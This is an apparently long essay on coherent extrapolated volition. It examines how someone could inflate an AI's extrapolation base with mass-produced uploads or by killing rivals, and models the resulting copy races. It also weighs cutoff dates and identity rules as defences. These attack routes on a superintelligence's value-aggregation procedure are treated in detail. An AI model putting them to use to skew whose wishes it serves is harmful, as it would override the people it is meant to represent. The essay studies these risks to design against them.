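# Cutoff dates for membership in an AI's extrapolation base, and the problem of when to announce them

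## What is an extrapolation base, and how could someone inflate it?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a superintelligent AI should do, if anyone learns to build one that reliably pursues the goal its designers give it. The AI would work out what wishes people would share if they knew more and had thought longer, and act on those. The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose wishes the AI works out. In the standard version, the base is everyone alive and each member counts equally, so a person can gain influence over the result by creating new members, whether children or digital copies of a mind. Creating members for that purpose is called inflation. One proposed defence is to count only beings that existed on a fixed cutoff date. How well that defence works depends a good deal on when the public hears about it.

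### What the AI would extrapolate

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is for A, from his volition, which is for B because he would pick B if he knew where the diamond was.

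Other corrections do more than supply a fact. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and tells himself that he is protecting Steve's victims. An AI that could read Fred's mind might find that his real motive is hatred, that he thinks hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to outgrow his hatreds. A Fred who had outgrown them would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

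CEV does this for everybody at once, including the ways people would change one another's minds, and looks for places where the extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's later explanatory page, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example that nearly everyone, however long they reflected, would object to an AI that turned them into paperclips, while people might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips but not interfere with their choice of toppings.

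Yudkowsky measures agreement by the strength and clarity of people's wishes as well as by how many people hold them, so a strong, settled preference in 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, confused one in 60%. He also wants the AI to need less agreement to block an outcome than to bring one about. Arbital concludes that if most people would get little out of hurting animals, a small group that strongly objected should be enough to protect them.

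The number of people on each side still matters a great deal, because agreement grows with each person who shares a wish and shrinks with each who opposes it. CEV is also only a starting procedure, and the AI may first learn from it that people want a different one. In the same paper, Yudkowsky suggests that a side that wins strongly enough might have to be able to rewrite the procedure entirely. He accepts that if 80% of humanity formed one bloc after extrapolation, it might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. A group that dominates the base at the start could therefore set the rules permanently.

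### Why everyone alive, and why equally

Yudkowsky's case for equal weight starts from distrust of the programmers, whom he calls "ordinary shmucks" with no claim to a larger vote than anyone else. He imagines a man named Dennis who thinks he ought to own the world. He then asks what a third party could advise if the programmers removed that person's own name from the advice, which would rule out "Give it to me." He also imagines al-Qaeda members building the AI, cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They would advise Yudkowsky to include the whole world in his extrapolation, since they could not get him to include only Muslims, and he would give them the same advice.

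He also rejects giving wiser people more weight. Somebody would first have to define wisdom, and programmers who built in their own definition would be taking over the world by proxy.

The practical aim is to give nobody a motive to fight over the AI's starting conditions. Arbital explains this using the idea of a Schelling point, an option that people can converge on because it stands out. Alice is unlikely to persuade Carol and Dennis to back an AI that extrapolates only Alice, but all three can back one that extrapolates everybody, even before any of them knows what it will conclude.

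The same reasoning limits the base to existing humans. Animals are left out at first because the humans in the base can vote to add them later if they favour it on reflection, whereas including them by mistake might be permanent, since they might outvote the humans. The dead are left out because they take no part in present politics and cannot withdraw their support, though the living may also decide to add them. Infants and uncontacted tribes have no political power either, but they are included because they will live in the future the AI shapes, ignoring them would be what Arbital calls being a jerk, and an exception would complicate a simple boundary.

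A reader's comment on the Arbital page disputes that equal weight stands out so clearly. A rich person might propose weights that follow present influence, and a traditionalist might want to include every human who has ever lived. Equal weight would also greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, so it seems unlikely to remove their reasons to fight. This is a serious objection to the claim that equality brings peace, but a weaker objection to the narrower claim that somebody has to choose any other set of weights.

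The definition also leaves open which day counts once the AI is ready to run. Yudkowsky's base is humanity's billions "as they exist today", and Arbital's is "currently existing humans".

### Dr. Evil's week

Wei Dai's story *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010) describes an attack that exploits that gap. Dai, whose 1998 design for digital cash is cited in the bitcoin white paper, posted the story on the forum LessWrong on 3 June 2010, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*.

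It is 2045. The Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, is running final tests on its AI and plans to start CEV in a week. Its rival Dr. Evil learns of this and cannot catch up. He can scan a brain and run it as software, but his uploads run too slowly to help him build his own AI. Then he realises he may not need one, because CEV gives every human equal weight and an upload is surely human. If he uploads himself and makes a trillion copies, he will be nearly the whole of humanity.

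Dr. Evil has storage for only a few hundred uploads, so he compresses them. A trillion identical copies take up barely more room than one, but the AI might treat identical copies as a single person. He therefore gives each copy a unique experience before adding it to the archive. The copies still share almost all their information, so the archive just fits, and he waits for the following week.

With N other people and n copies, the others hold a share of N/(N + n). For eight billion people and a trillion copies, that is 8/1,008, or about 0.8%. Dr. Evil holds the remaining 99.2%, and each ordinary person's weight has fallen by a factor of 126. Without compression, the same space would hold only three hundred uploads, giving him about four millionths of one percent. To fit a trillion copies, he can use only about three ten-billionths of an upload's size for whatever makes each one different.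 If an upload took a petabyte, that would be about 300 kilobytes, too little to hold much of a distinct life.

The number of copies an attacker needs depends on how the AI combines wishes. If every member counts equally, eight billion copies would match everyone else's combined weight, and 792 billion would reduce the others to 1%. Some other rules are far easier to exploit. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in a bargaining scheme where a randomly chosen member becomes dictator if talks fail. Suppose 1% of members sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. The rest would then concede everything to avoid a 1% chance of hell. An attacker who could manufacture such minds would need only about 81 million to reach 1%. Yudkowsky considered this flaw reason enough to reject the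 scheme.

Someone could also inflate the base by accident. One commenter on the story imagined a scientist who has never heard of CEV and who splits himself into trillions of copies to test hypotheses, planning to merge them when one finds the answer. If the AI ran before they merged, the copies would outnumber everyone else in the base, and the scientist's wishes would largely determine the outcome.

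Wei Dai used the story to question the philosophy behind CEV, which he suspected was wrong. In the comments, he traced the weakness to two principles that CEV shares with preference utilitarianism: give people what they want, and give each person equal weight when they want different things. Anyone who wants to keep CEV has to fix this weakness, and the 207 comments under *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* contain several attempts.

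### Would the copies win?

A commenter called D_Alex argued that the copies would not cohere. Each wants to rule, so they would have a trillion separate wishes, and the remaining 1% of humanity, which does agree on things, would outweigh them. Another commenter, dclayh, argued that the wishes would cancel out, because a trillion others would oppose each copy's wish to rule. This works if each copy wants to rule personally. JoshuaZ pointed out that it fails if Dr. Evil would be content with any Dr. Evil in charge, or wants to destroy the world. In either case, the copies would all want the same outcome. Elithrion argued that the 99% who are Dr. Evil would probably cohere better than the 1% who are not.

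Yudkowsky's bias towards blocking might still help the 1%, but it is hard to rely on. He thought a strong win might change the procedure, including that bias, and a bloc of 99% is such a win.

Other commenters wanted the AI to discount minds that resemble each other, so that all the Dr. Evils together would count for little more than one person. Blueberry suggested counting hours of distinct experience. If Dr. Evil has lived 300,000 hours and a copy differs from him by one, the copy counts as 1/300,000 of a person. If everyone else has also lived 300,000 hours on average, it would take about 2.4 quadrillion copies to match humanity, far more than the ten trillion Blueberry thought would swamp it. But this discount only raises the number of copies needed, and cheaper storage makes that number easier to reach. Blueberry also suggested counting the first copy's wish for a given goal a tenth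 as much as the original's, the next copy's a hundredth as much, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 10/9 of one person.

Such a discount, if harsh enough to stop Dr. Evil, also penalises ordinary people for agreeing. Tiiba compared it to an election with one vote per party, in which a tiny sect gets almost as much say as the Democrats. PhilGoetz feared that it would give the insane great weight and close-knit cultures very little, with each of the large religions perhaps counting as one person. JoshuaZ asked whether identical twins raised together should count for less than two strangers. Dr. Evil could also evade the discount by manufacturing minds that differ in every respect except the one he cares about.

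The most hopeful reply was that extrapolation would reform Dr. Evil. He is human, so a wiser version of him might repudiate the whole scheme, as the better Fred repudiates the murder. Baughn answered that one should assume the harder case, in which he stays evil after any amount of reflection, perhaps because of brain damage. Vladimir_Nesov thought that even the most twisted person keeps some sympathy for others, and that even a small share of a very large future would do them a lot of good. Wei Dai replied that people also like to see their enemies suffer, and that this desire may outweigh weak sympathy. CarlShulman saw little evidence that thinking faster and knowing more would radically change something like the desire for status.

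Sixteen years later, people are still arguing about this. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a blog post from spring 2026, argues that much of what looks like evil in autocrats comes from the demands of keeping power, and that almost anyone freed from those demands and made wiser would want a world full of flourishing people. One commenter disagreed and rated an AI under Putin's control as worse than human extinction. No one can test either view yet. Even if the optimistic view is right, it doesn't justify equal weighting, because a reformed Dr. Evil with 99.2% of the weight might be kind to everybody but would still be deciding for them. The post compares Putin's extrapolated wishes with an empty or inhuman future, and its author would still prefer his own values and a broad base.

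Two other proposed fixes failed. Scott Alexander suggested that the AI commit to destroying the copies of anyone who had cloned himself a trillion times, which would deter the attempt and so leave people better off. Wei Dai asked by whose standard they would be better off, since Dr. Evil's copies already make up 99% of the people whose wishes set the standard. Alexander withdrew the idea. Another commenter proposed extrapolating all the humans who *could* exist, so that making copies would gain nothing. Wei Dai answered that the AI would then need a definition of a human mind, and if it based that definition on the average existing human, Dr. Evil could shift the average.

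The difficulty would exist without CEV. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. The paper allows that a state might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to remove the incentive to make them, even if each copy matters morally as much as anyone else. Enforcing such limits requires a government that can see what happens inside private computers, but Dr. Evil keeps his archive on his own hardware and nobody knows about it.

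These repairs change what the copies want, how much they count, or whether anyone may make them. But Dr. Evil also needs time to make the copies. He hears the rule a week before the AI applies it, he already owns a working scanner, and the AI will count everyone who exists when it runs. He would gain nothing from the copies if he heard the rule a week later, or if the AI counted only people who existed before he heard it.

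## What must a dated cutoff specify?

The idea of a cutoff date came up in the first discussion of Dr. Evil's attack. In the comments under *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, Alexandros tried to make extrapolating every possible human workable by having the AI learn from existing people what a human mind is. He thought this would resist copying but not mass murder, because an attacker could wipe out certain kinds of people before the AI learned from them. So he suggested starting from the population when the idea of CEV appeared, or having the AI infer whether anyone had gamed the procedure. Another commenter mentioned the populations of 2000 and 1900, and Blueberry suggested starting with people born before about 2005.

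An AI that could infer whether anyone had cheated would not need a cutoff date. Gunnar_Zarncke defended a similar rule elsewhere in the thread, arguing that the AI should ignore any deliberate change in the number of people, whether by cloning, birth control or murder. Jiro objected that the AI would then have to add a couple of million Carthaginians to make up for the ones Rome wiped out. Zarncke answered that Rome was not trying to hack CEV. His narrower rule, which ignores only changes meant to hack CEV, seems fair, but it requires the AI to judge motives, and people often have several. A couple might have a fifth child partly because they want one and partly because they like the idea of another vote. With a cutoff date, the AI would only have to determine when the child arrived.

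A dated cutoff must specify an exact moment. A cutoff set at the origin of CEV would be ambiguous, because Yudkowsky's paper came out in 2004 but he must have had the idea earlier. Even a calendar date is vague, since a day begins about 25 hours earlier on some Pacific islands than on others, and more than 370,000 babies are born worldwide in that time. A more exact rule would admit everybody alive at a stated second of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the standard behind the world's clocks.

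A timestamp might also help the AI finish. About four people are born and two die every second, so an AI that kept updating its list might never settle on an answer. But this is a weak argument for any particular date, because a day's births add less than 0.005% to the world's population and would rarely change what people agree on. The AI could also finish by fixing its list when it starts, though that is the timing Dr. Evil wants.

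Yudkowsky's view of morality gives a better argument for a date in the past. On his Arbital page, he equates what is right, for a person speaking at a given time, with that person's extrapolated volition, but he holds that later changes to the person's brain don't change the answer. If everybody took a pill that made them want to murder, murder would still be wrong. But if the AI extrapolates whoever exists when it runs, anybody who changes the population beforehand also changes what the AI will treat as right. Setting the cutoff before anyone could act on the rule prevents this. People who support CEV only as a fair compromise need not accept this view of morality, and for them the case for a past date depends on how much manipulation it stops.

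### Three dates and five rules

How much an attacker can do about a cutoff date depends on two other dates. On the announcement date, the public learns the membership rule. On the application date, the AI carries out the extrapolation. The order differs between the story and Alexandros's proposal:

- In Dr. Evil's story, the announcement comes first, and the cutoff and application follow together a week later.
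- If somebody had adopted Alexandros's proposal in 2010 and ran the AI in 2045, the cutoff would fall in 2004, the announcement in 2010 and the application in 2045.

The announcement window is the time between an announcement and a later cutoff, when people can still create members. Dr. Evil's window lasts a week. Alexandros's proposal has no window because its cutoff is backdated, meaning that it is earlier than the announcement.

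If the AI counts everyone alive at application, the window could easily last decades. On Arbital, Yudkowsky wants people to agree on CEV early, so they can set up ways to hold whoever later builds the AI to it. The organisers therefore have a good reason to announce early, since people can't agree to a rule they haven't been told about. But an early announcement gives attackers more time unless the cutoff comes early too.

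The organisers could set the cutoff in at least five ways. The table assumes that members who die after the cutoff keep their place.

| Rule | Does creating members pay? | Does killing rivals pay? | Other ways to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced future date | Yes, until the date | Yes, until the date | Lobbying for a later date |
| Date of announcement | For insiders, and for anyone fast enough if the day has hours left | For the same people | Leaking the announcement |
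| Backdated | Only for someone who guessed the rule beforehand | Only for someone who guessed the rule beforehand | Lobbying for a date that favours one's own group |
| Secret | As a gamble, until the organisers reveal that the date has passed | As a gamble, until the same moment | Leaking the date, or quietly changing it |
| Drawn at random | As a gamble, if the draw can produce a future date | As a gamble, on the same condition | Rigging the draw |

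The announcement date looks like the simplest cutoff, but the organisers must also specify a time, and it has to be before they start speaking. If they hold a press conference at noon and set the cutoff at midnight, Dr. Evil has twelve hours, which may be enough because his method depends on compressing copies rather than raising them. Even with an earlier cutoff, the organisers' staff will have known about it for longer than the public.

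Choosing the cutoff date at random helps only if the draw excludes future dates. If the organisers draw a date evenly from the next ten years, a copy made three years in has a 70% chance of counting, and a trillion copies made on the first day would almost certainly count. If the draw runs from ten years before the announcement to ten years after it, first-day copies still have a 50% chance. If the draw includes only past dates, copies made after the announcement have no chance. This works like a backdated cutoff, except that the organisers can't pick the year that suits them.

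### Must members stay alive until the AI runs?

An attacker can manipulate the set of living people without creating anyone. As one commenter under *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* pointed out, Dr. Evil could kill everyone else, or everyone who disagrees with him. A government could manipulate the set less conspicuously by spending its medical budget on the people whose values it likes.

Killing opponents after the cutoff can change the result only if the rule has a survival condition, meaning that members must still be alive when the rule is applied. Suppose three billion people want one thing and five billion want the opposite. To equal the larger side, the smaller side needs either two billion new members or two billion deaths among its opponents. Killing two billion people would be far harder than adding members by filling a disk with uploads, but killing fewer people might also be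 enough to change some results. Yudkowsky wants a determined minority to be able to block an outcome such as cruelty to animals, so under a survival condition, anyone who wants that outcome has a reason to kill the minority.

The condition would distort the base even if nobody committed a crime. About 6.4 billion people were alive in 2004, and roughly two billion of them will probably have died by 2045. Most of them will have been old, and countries where people die young will have lost more than their share of places in the base.

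If members who die after the cutoff stay in the base, killing them or letting them die doesn't remove their weight. Alexandros's date needs this provision to stop mass murder as well as copying. But the provision fits poorly with Yudkowsky's decision to leave out the dead. In Arbital's words, the physicist Leo Szilard, who died in 1964, "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us".

Unlike Szilard, people who die while waiting for the AI were alive when the organisers asked for support, and they might have refused it if they had known that dying would cancel their membership. Yudkowsky's reasoning is therefore compatible with a rule that requires members to have existed at the cutoff and to have been alive at the announcement. Under such a rule, someone who is killed before the announcement can lose their place, but the killer could not have been responding to the announcement, and killing a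 member afterwards would not remove them from the base.

The AI still has to work out what a dead member would have wanted. If it has only a few letters and some neighbours' memories, it will have to guess, perhaps from what similar people want. An attacker might then kill a rival and destroy the letters in the hope of a more favourable guess. This is a much smaller gain than removing the rival from the base, and a careful AI could limit it further by refusing to guess in favour of whoever destroyed the evidence.

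### Which version of a person counts?

A membership cutoff determines who belongs to the base, but it leaves open whether the AI should extrapolate members as they were at the cutoff or as they are when it runs. One commenter under *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* worried about technologies or ideas that change how people's brains work and happen to be popular when the AI runs. If the AI uses people's minds as they are at that point, a past membership cutoff doesn't prevent anyone with a propaganda network, or a drug that makes people obedient, from using it on members before then.

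Using people's minds as they were at the cutoff removes that motive. It also better fits the argument from morality, which concerns changes to people's brains as much as changes in the number of people. But the AI would have to reconstruct billions of past minds from present ones. Extrapolation would restore most of the facts people had learned since the cutoff, because it adds knowledge anyway. It might not restore changes of character, such as those that come from raising a child or recovering from an addiction.

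Infants make the choice harder. A baby born the day before a 2004 cutoff would be 41 in 2045. If the AI extrapolates from the newborn, who has hardly any wishes, it has to imagine an upbringing, and that imagined upbringing would decide most of the result. If it extrapolates from the 41-year-old, it works with a real adult, but everyone who raised and taught that person has had a chance to shape the outcome. For infants, using the 41-year-old seems better, since ordinary upbringing is a slow and unreliable way to influence the result. That reason would not hold if a society took control of all upbringing for this purpose.

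Blueberry wanted to avoid the problem by starting with adults only. NancyLebovitz objected that children may know things about what children need that most adults have forgotten. Blueberry thought this was a good point but replied that extrapolated adults would remember more. But those adults would remember their own childhoods, not those of children alive now.

### Embryos, frozen patients and stored minds

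Nearly 100 million children are in the womb at any time, equal to a little over 1% of the people alive. Yudkowsky's page includes very young children and doesn't mention embryos. Conception is a poor dividing line, because an embryo can split into twins for about two weeks afterwards, so it may not yet be settled how many people it will become. Using conception would also let an attacker gain members by fertilising eggs in a laboratory and freezing them, which is far quicker than having children. Birth is easier to date and count. A third option is to require some level of mental development, but then the organisers need to agree on a test and somebody has to apply it to past minds. Any exact line will treat some nearly identical cases differently, such as children born a minute before and a minute after the cutoff if the AI counts from birth.

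Arbital includes cryonics patients, people whose bodies or brains were frozen after legal death in the hope that later technology can revive them, but only if they are retrievable. With a cutoff, a patient qualifies if the frozen brain still held the person's mind on that date. People may not be able to tell until long afterwards, when revival works or clearly fails. The AI can settle it then without reopening membership, because the answer depends on the state of the brain at the cutoff. If the rule has a survival condition, the organisers also have to decide whether a frozen person counts as alive, and a rival could exclude that person by switching off the freezer.

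A dated cutoff must specify whether an upload has to be running at the cutoff to count as existing, or only stored. If it has to be running, an upload whose computer is down for repairs is excluded, although nobody would exclude a person under anaesthetic. A hostile data-centre owner could also exclude thousands of uploads by pausing them for a second at the cutoff. If stored minds count, however, then so do all the minds Dr. Evil adds to his archive before the cutoff.

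Dr. Evil could save even more space by storing one upload and a short program that generates the differences on demand, instead of a trillion sets of differences. Whether a trillion minds exist on his disk is then close to a question of definition. A sensible rule might require each mind to have run before the cutoff and left its own record, which would exclude minds that a program could merely produce. But if each copy in the story got its unique experience by running briefly, only a cutoff before Dr. Evil began would exclude the copies.

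This is a strong argument for an early cutoff, since a date before anyone can upload a mind avoids most of these cases. A cutoff before the first attempt to manufacture voters also removes the need for unpleasant rules about how people were conceived or gestated. Blueberry wanted the first round to exclude everyone conceived with laboratory help, including by IVF, to be certain of blocking manufactured humans. Other commenters found this absurd, since such people are no different from anybody else. NancyLebovitz thought that requiring gestation in a human womb would be enough of a bottleneck.

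### Copies made after the date

The most serious gap concerns copies of people who already belong. Suppose the cutoff is 2004 and Dr. Evil was alive then. In 2045 he makes his trillion copies, all of whom remember 2004. Each can claim to be a person who existed at the cutoff, and on some views of personal identity each would be right. If the AI accepts the claim, the cutoff doesn't exclude the copies.

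The rule must therefore give each mind that exists at the cutoff one membership, however many copies are later made of it. If a scan destroys the original brain, the upload takes over the membership. If the original survives, it and the upload share one membership. Zarncke, drawing a comparison with wills, argued that in an ordinary inheritance children born after the ancestor's death benefit only through their parent's share, whereas a family trust might pay every descendant equally. He thought the same rules would probably apply to clones. A cutoff works only if membership follows the ordinary inheritance rule, with copies sharing their original's membership.

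Copies may disagree about how to use what they share. In a discussion of copying in general, jimrandomh recommended that people decide how their copies should treat one another before making any, while they don't yet know which copy they will be. But red75 asked what happens if a copy later has an experience that changes its goals and can't persuade the other to release it from the agreement. The AI could instead divide the weight equally, so each of a thousand copies gets a thousandth.

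However, equal division lets an attacker take most of a rival's vote. Suppose he secretly scans the rival, makes 999 copies and alters them all to be loyal to him. The rival's own wishes then get a thousandth of the vote's weight and the attacker's get the rest, though he has not killed anyone or added a member. Requiring consent would help, but the attacker could forge it. Extrapolating the mind as it was at the cutoff is a better defence, because every copy traces back to the same earlier mind, so altering the copies doesn't affect the result.

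A dated cutoff also avoids the problem of counting members who split or merge, provided the date falls before they start doing so. One commenter expected people in the future to split and recombine all the time, as computer processes do, and concluded that any ethical theory that depends on counting individuals "appears doomed". That may be right about the future, but with an early enough cutoff, people need to be counted only at one moment in the past, when nearly everybody had one body and one brain.

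### How could the AI tell who existed?

In a comment on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, Mitchell_Porter doubted that the AI would need to examine everybody. He argued that "coherent" in CEV does not mean "collective", and that the AI would mostly work out its principles from how human minds make decisions in general. If so, an accurate list of members matters less. But the AI would still have to learn about human minds from particular ones, and a trillion copies of Dr. Evil would be an unrepresentative sample. Yudkowsky's version of CEV also measures how many people share a wish, so the AI would need at least a good estimate of that number.

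For people with bodies, age is strong evidence that they were alive at the cutoff. If the AI runs twenty years after the cutoff, anybody who is clearly thirty qualifies. A forged birth certificate won't hide a child's age from someone who can examine teeth and bones, and an attacker can't raise a thirty-year-old in five years unless somebody invents a way to speed up growth. It is harder to verify people born close to the cutoff and people who have died. A forger could invent a village and fill its register with dead residents. To fool a superintelligence, though, the forger would also have to make old satellite photographs, records of food deliveries and taxes, the DNA of supposed relatives and the memories of everyone nearby match the register, which would be very hard.

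Membership should not depend on having documents. Millions of births go unregistered each year, and the uncontacted tribes that Arbital includes in the base have no documents. In the Indian state of Assam, strict demands for old documents excluded people who had been present. If membership required documents, an attacker could also remove a whole district from the base by burning its archive instead of killing its residents.

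Digital minds are harder to date because files don't age. A file made yesterday can be identical to one made twenty years ago, and its owner can set its timestamp to any date. The best available proof is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number that anyone can compute from the file and that practically no other file will share. If the owner published the fingerprint in a newspaper before the cutoff, the file must have existed by then. However, a published fingerprint shows very little about how many files existed, because a standard method called a Merkle tree lets a single 32-byte fingerprint cover a trillion files, with a proof of only about 1.3 kilobytes for each. A fingerprint also can't show that a file contained a mind that had ever run.

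The AI will sometimes have to decide without proof whether a mind existed before the cutoff. If it weighted each doubtful mind by its probability of having existed in time, a trillion files from one archive, each with a 1% chance, would count as ten billion members, more than all of humanity. Those files are probably all genuine or all fake, so the AI should require much stronger evidence before admitting them. It can be generous with a single human being without documents, because admitting one person by mistake reduces everyone else's weight by about one part in eight billion, while a mistake about the archive could take away nearly all of it.

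### Looking for the AI's precursors

Instead of checking a date, an AI could look for a causal connection with its own past. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposed such a method in 2022 called PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance. The AI first looks for its precursors, which are agents whose choices could have led to it never running. It then works out which precursors are the users it should serve, since some might be agents that nobody meant it to obey. Finally, it infers what those users wanted and helps them get it. The method uses infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory Kosoy helped develop, which describes how an AI can reason about which computations the physical world is running. In principle, this lets the AI recognise an agent from what happened in the world, without relying on anybody's records.

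PreDCA would handle some of the hard cases well. Forged people could not have stopped the AI from running, because they never existed, and minds created after the AI starts come too late to be precursors. Dr. Evil's archived copies would probably not qualify either, since they are inactive and make no choices that could affect the launch.

However, PreDCA gives some odd results when used to define the base for CEV. An uncontacted tribe or a newborn baby might not qualify because they may have had no power to stop the AI, although Yudkowsky wants to include both. Someone who could have changed the course of history in 1800 might qualify, unless the classification step leaves out the dead. PreDCA also looks back from the moment the AI starts, not from the moment people hear about the rule. If Dr. Evil learned of the rule a week before the launch, he could run some of his copies and have them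 try to sabotage it. Even if they failed, the fact that they could have succeeded might be enough to make them precursors.

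## When does announcing a date start a race?

Announcing a future cutoff gives people time to create members, but they have a reason to do so only if the extra influence is worth more than the new members cost. A small illustrative model, with invented numbers, makes this comparison exact. It assumes that a group's influence over the AI is proportional to its size.

Suppose N people exist, and an attacker adds n copies of himself at a cost of c each. Full control of the outcome would be worth V to him. His copies make up n/(N + n) of the base, so his payoff is:

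V·n/(N + n) − c·n

Each copy adds less than the one before, because the more of the base he already holds, the more a new copy dilutes his own earlier ones. When he has n copies, one more raises his share by about N/(N + n)². He should keep going until the value of that increase, V·N/(N + n)², has fallen to c. At that point N + n equals √(VN/c), so his best number of copies is:

n = √(VN/c) − N

This is above zero only if c is below V/N. The first copy gives him about 1/N of the base, which is worth V/N. If that doesn't cover the copy's cost, c, no later copy is worth making either.

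If there are 8 billion people and control is worth $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year, copying is profitable if each added member costs less than $12,500. Children cost more than that, at least in rich countries. González and Trommlerová (2023), in *Cash Transfers and Fertility*, cite an estimate of €479 to €551 a month for a young child in Spain in 2018, or more than €17,000 over three years. At these prices, nobody would gain by having a child purely for its weight. But control of a superintelligence might well be worth a hundred times as much, which would raise the limit to $1.25 million, and having children for their weight would be profitable too.

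Copies could be far cheaper. Suppose each costs one trillionth of V, or $100 if V is $100 trillion. Then VN/c is 8 × 10²¹, and its square root is about 89.4 billion. Subtracting the 8 billion people who already exist leaves about 81.4 billion copies, which hold 91% of the weight. They cost the attacker 8% of V, for a net gain of 83% of V. He has no reason to make Dr. Evil's full trillion at this price, since that would cost all of V and still leave him slightly short of full control.

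Everyone else's share in this model is √(cN/V), or 8.9% in the example. If copies become a hundred times cheaper, that share falls by a factor of ten, to 0.9%.

### What a rival changes

Suppose a second attacker finds out about the 81 billion copies. He wants control for himself and gets nothing from the first attacker's share. His best reply is to make about 210 billion copies. The first attacker then does best by raising his total to 249 billion, and after another round or two they each stop at about 250 billion.

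The stopping point follows from the same reasoning as before. Let T be the total number of members, including both sets of copies. If a rival has n copies, one more raises his share by about (T − n)/T², so he stops when V(T − n)/T² equals c. If both rivals have the same number, n is (T − N)/2 and T − n is (T + N)/2. Substituting this gives 2cT² − VT − VN = 0, and the positive solution is:

T = (V/4c) × (1 + √(1 + 8cN/V))

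In the example, V/4c is 250 billion and the square root is about 1.03, so T is about 508 billion. The original 8 billion people keep 1.6% of the weight.

Both attackers would have done better by making fewer copies. Each ends up with 49% of the weight after spending a quarter of V, for a net gain of 24% of V. If they had agreed to stop at 40 billion copies each, each would have had 45% of the weight for 4% of V. But an attacker who expected his rival to keep that agreement would do best by secretly making 171 billion. As the number of rivals grows, total membership approaches V/c, or a trillion, and together the rivals spend nearly all of V on copies.

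A race can start even if only one person wants to rule. Suppose an attacker faces a coalition that only wants to keep weight out of his hands, and that values keeping all of it from him at V. The attacker makes 250 billion copies and the coalition makes 242 billion. The coalition spends almost a quarter of V to hold him to half the weight, which is still much better for it than letting him take 91%. However, the people who existed before the announcement again hold only 1.6% directly, and they depend on the coalition's copies to vote the way the coalition promised.

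### How the announcement window limits production

These numbers hold only if the attackers have enough time. If an attacker can make r members a day and the announcement window lasts w days, he makes r × w members or √(VN/c) − N, whichever is smaller.

With children, there is also a delay before the first new member arrives. *Announcement effects of health policy reforms* (Brunner and Kuhn, 2013) found an average pregnancy of 276 days in Austrian birth records. A six-month window is therefore too short to conceive and bear a child before the cutoff, barring a very premature birth. Even a long window would add little to the base. If a movement whose members have a million babies a year doubled that rate as soon as they heard the rule, it would add about nine million extra people in a ten-year window, or 0.1% of the base.

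Copying an upload could take seconds. A machine that made one copy a second would make about 605,000 during Dr. Evil's week, so he would need about 135,000 such machines to reach 81 billion. If he could also copy each new copy, and had enough hardware to hold them all, the number would double at every step. Starting from one upload, he would pass 81 billion after 37 doublings, which would take about a day and a half at an hour per doubling.

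The time needed to copy an upload depends on its size. If an upload takes up a petabyte, a fast drive that writes ten gigabytes a second needs 28 hours to copy it. Compression saves Dr. Evil most of this time. One drive would need almost a year to write his archive, but fifty drives could write it in a week.

The organisers could try to choose a window short enough to be harmless. To keep an attacker's copies below 1% of the base, they must limit him to about 81 million. A window of two and a half years would be short enough if he makes one copy a second, but it would have to be less than a day if he makes a thousand. The organisers don't know how fast he can make copies, and he has every reason to hide it. If the window is too short for anyone to make as many copies as they want, whoever already owns the most hardware has the advantage.

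### Where the model could mislead

The model's biggest weakness is its assumption that influence is proportional to numbers, which need not be true of CEV. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI discounts a wish for three reasons besides opposition from other people: "spread" if it can't predict what the person would want, "muddle" if the person's wishes contradict each other, and "distance" if the wish would be hard to explain to the person as they are now. These discounts weaken requests for action more quickly than they weaken objections. The AI requires more agreement for narrower outcomes.

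The way the extrapolation weighs wishes could help or hurt an attacker who manufactures minds. Clear wishes outweigh muddled ones, and ordinary people's wishes are often muddled. If the attacker copies a mind with simple, settled wishes, each copy might count for several ordinary people. But if he wants something as specific as his own permanent rule, he may need nearly everybody to agree, not just a modest majority.

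One way to allow for this is to suppose that the attacker gains V if he reaches some required share of the base and nothing if he falls short. With 8 billion other people and copies at a trillionth of V, the numbers are:

| Share required | Copies needed | Cost as a share of V |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 billion | 0.09% |
| 50% | 8 billion | 0.8% |
| 90% | 72 billion | 7.2% |
| 99% | 792 billion | 79% |
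| 99.9% | 8 trillion | 800% |

A very demanding rule would make seizing control unprofitable at this price. It would do much less against an attacker who only wants to block something, since the AI requires less agreement for that. Another form of sabotage may be even cheaper. Yudkowsky wants a young AI to stop safely, or call a programmer, if humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, so someone who would be happy for the project to fail could try to fill the base with minds that contradict themselves.

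The model also assumes that every copy costs the same. The first would be very expensive, since the attacker needs a scanner, and later ones would be cheap until he ran out of hardware. A large initial cost doesn't change the best number of copies for someone who goes ahead, but fewer people can afford to. The model also assumes that the copies remain loyal after extrapolation, which several commenters on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* doubted.

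Finally, an attacker may not believe the announcement. If he thinks the AI will apply the rule only with probability p, he should replace V with pV. (An attacker who is unsure of the date can discount his copies in a similar way.) In the example, copying is still worthwhile as long as p is above 0.8%. At 1%, he would make about 940 million copies and hold 11% of the base if the AI did run. So when copies are this cheap, an announcement could start a race even if hardly anybody takes it seriously.

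### How parents respond to a deadline

Nobody has uploaded a person yet, so there is no direct evidence about copying. But there is quite good evidence about how parents respond to cutoff dates, because governments sometimes make a payment depend on whether a child is born before or after a certain day.

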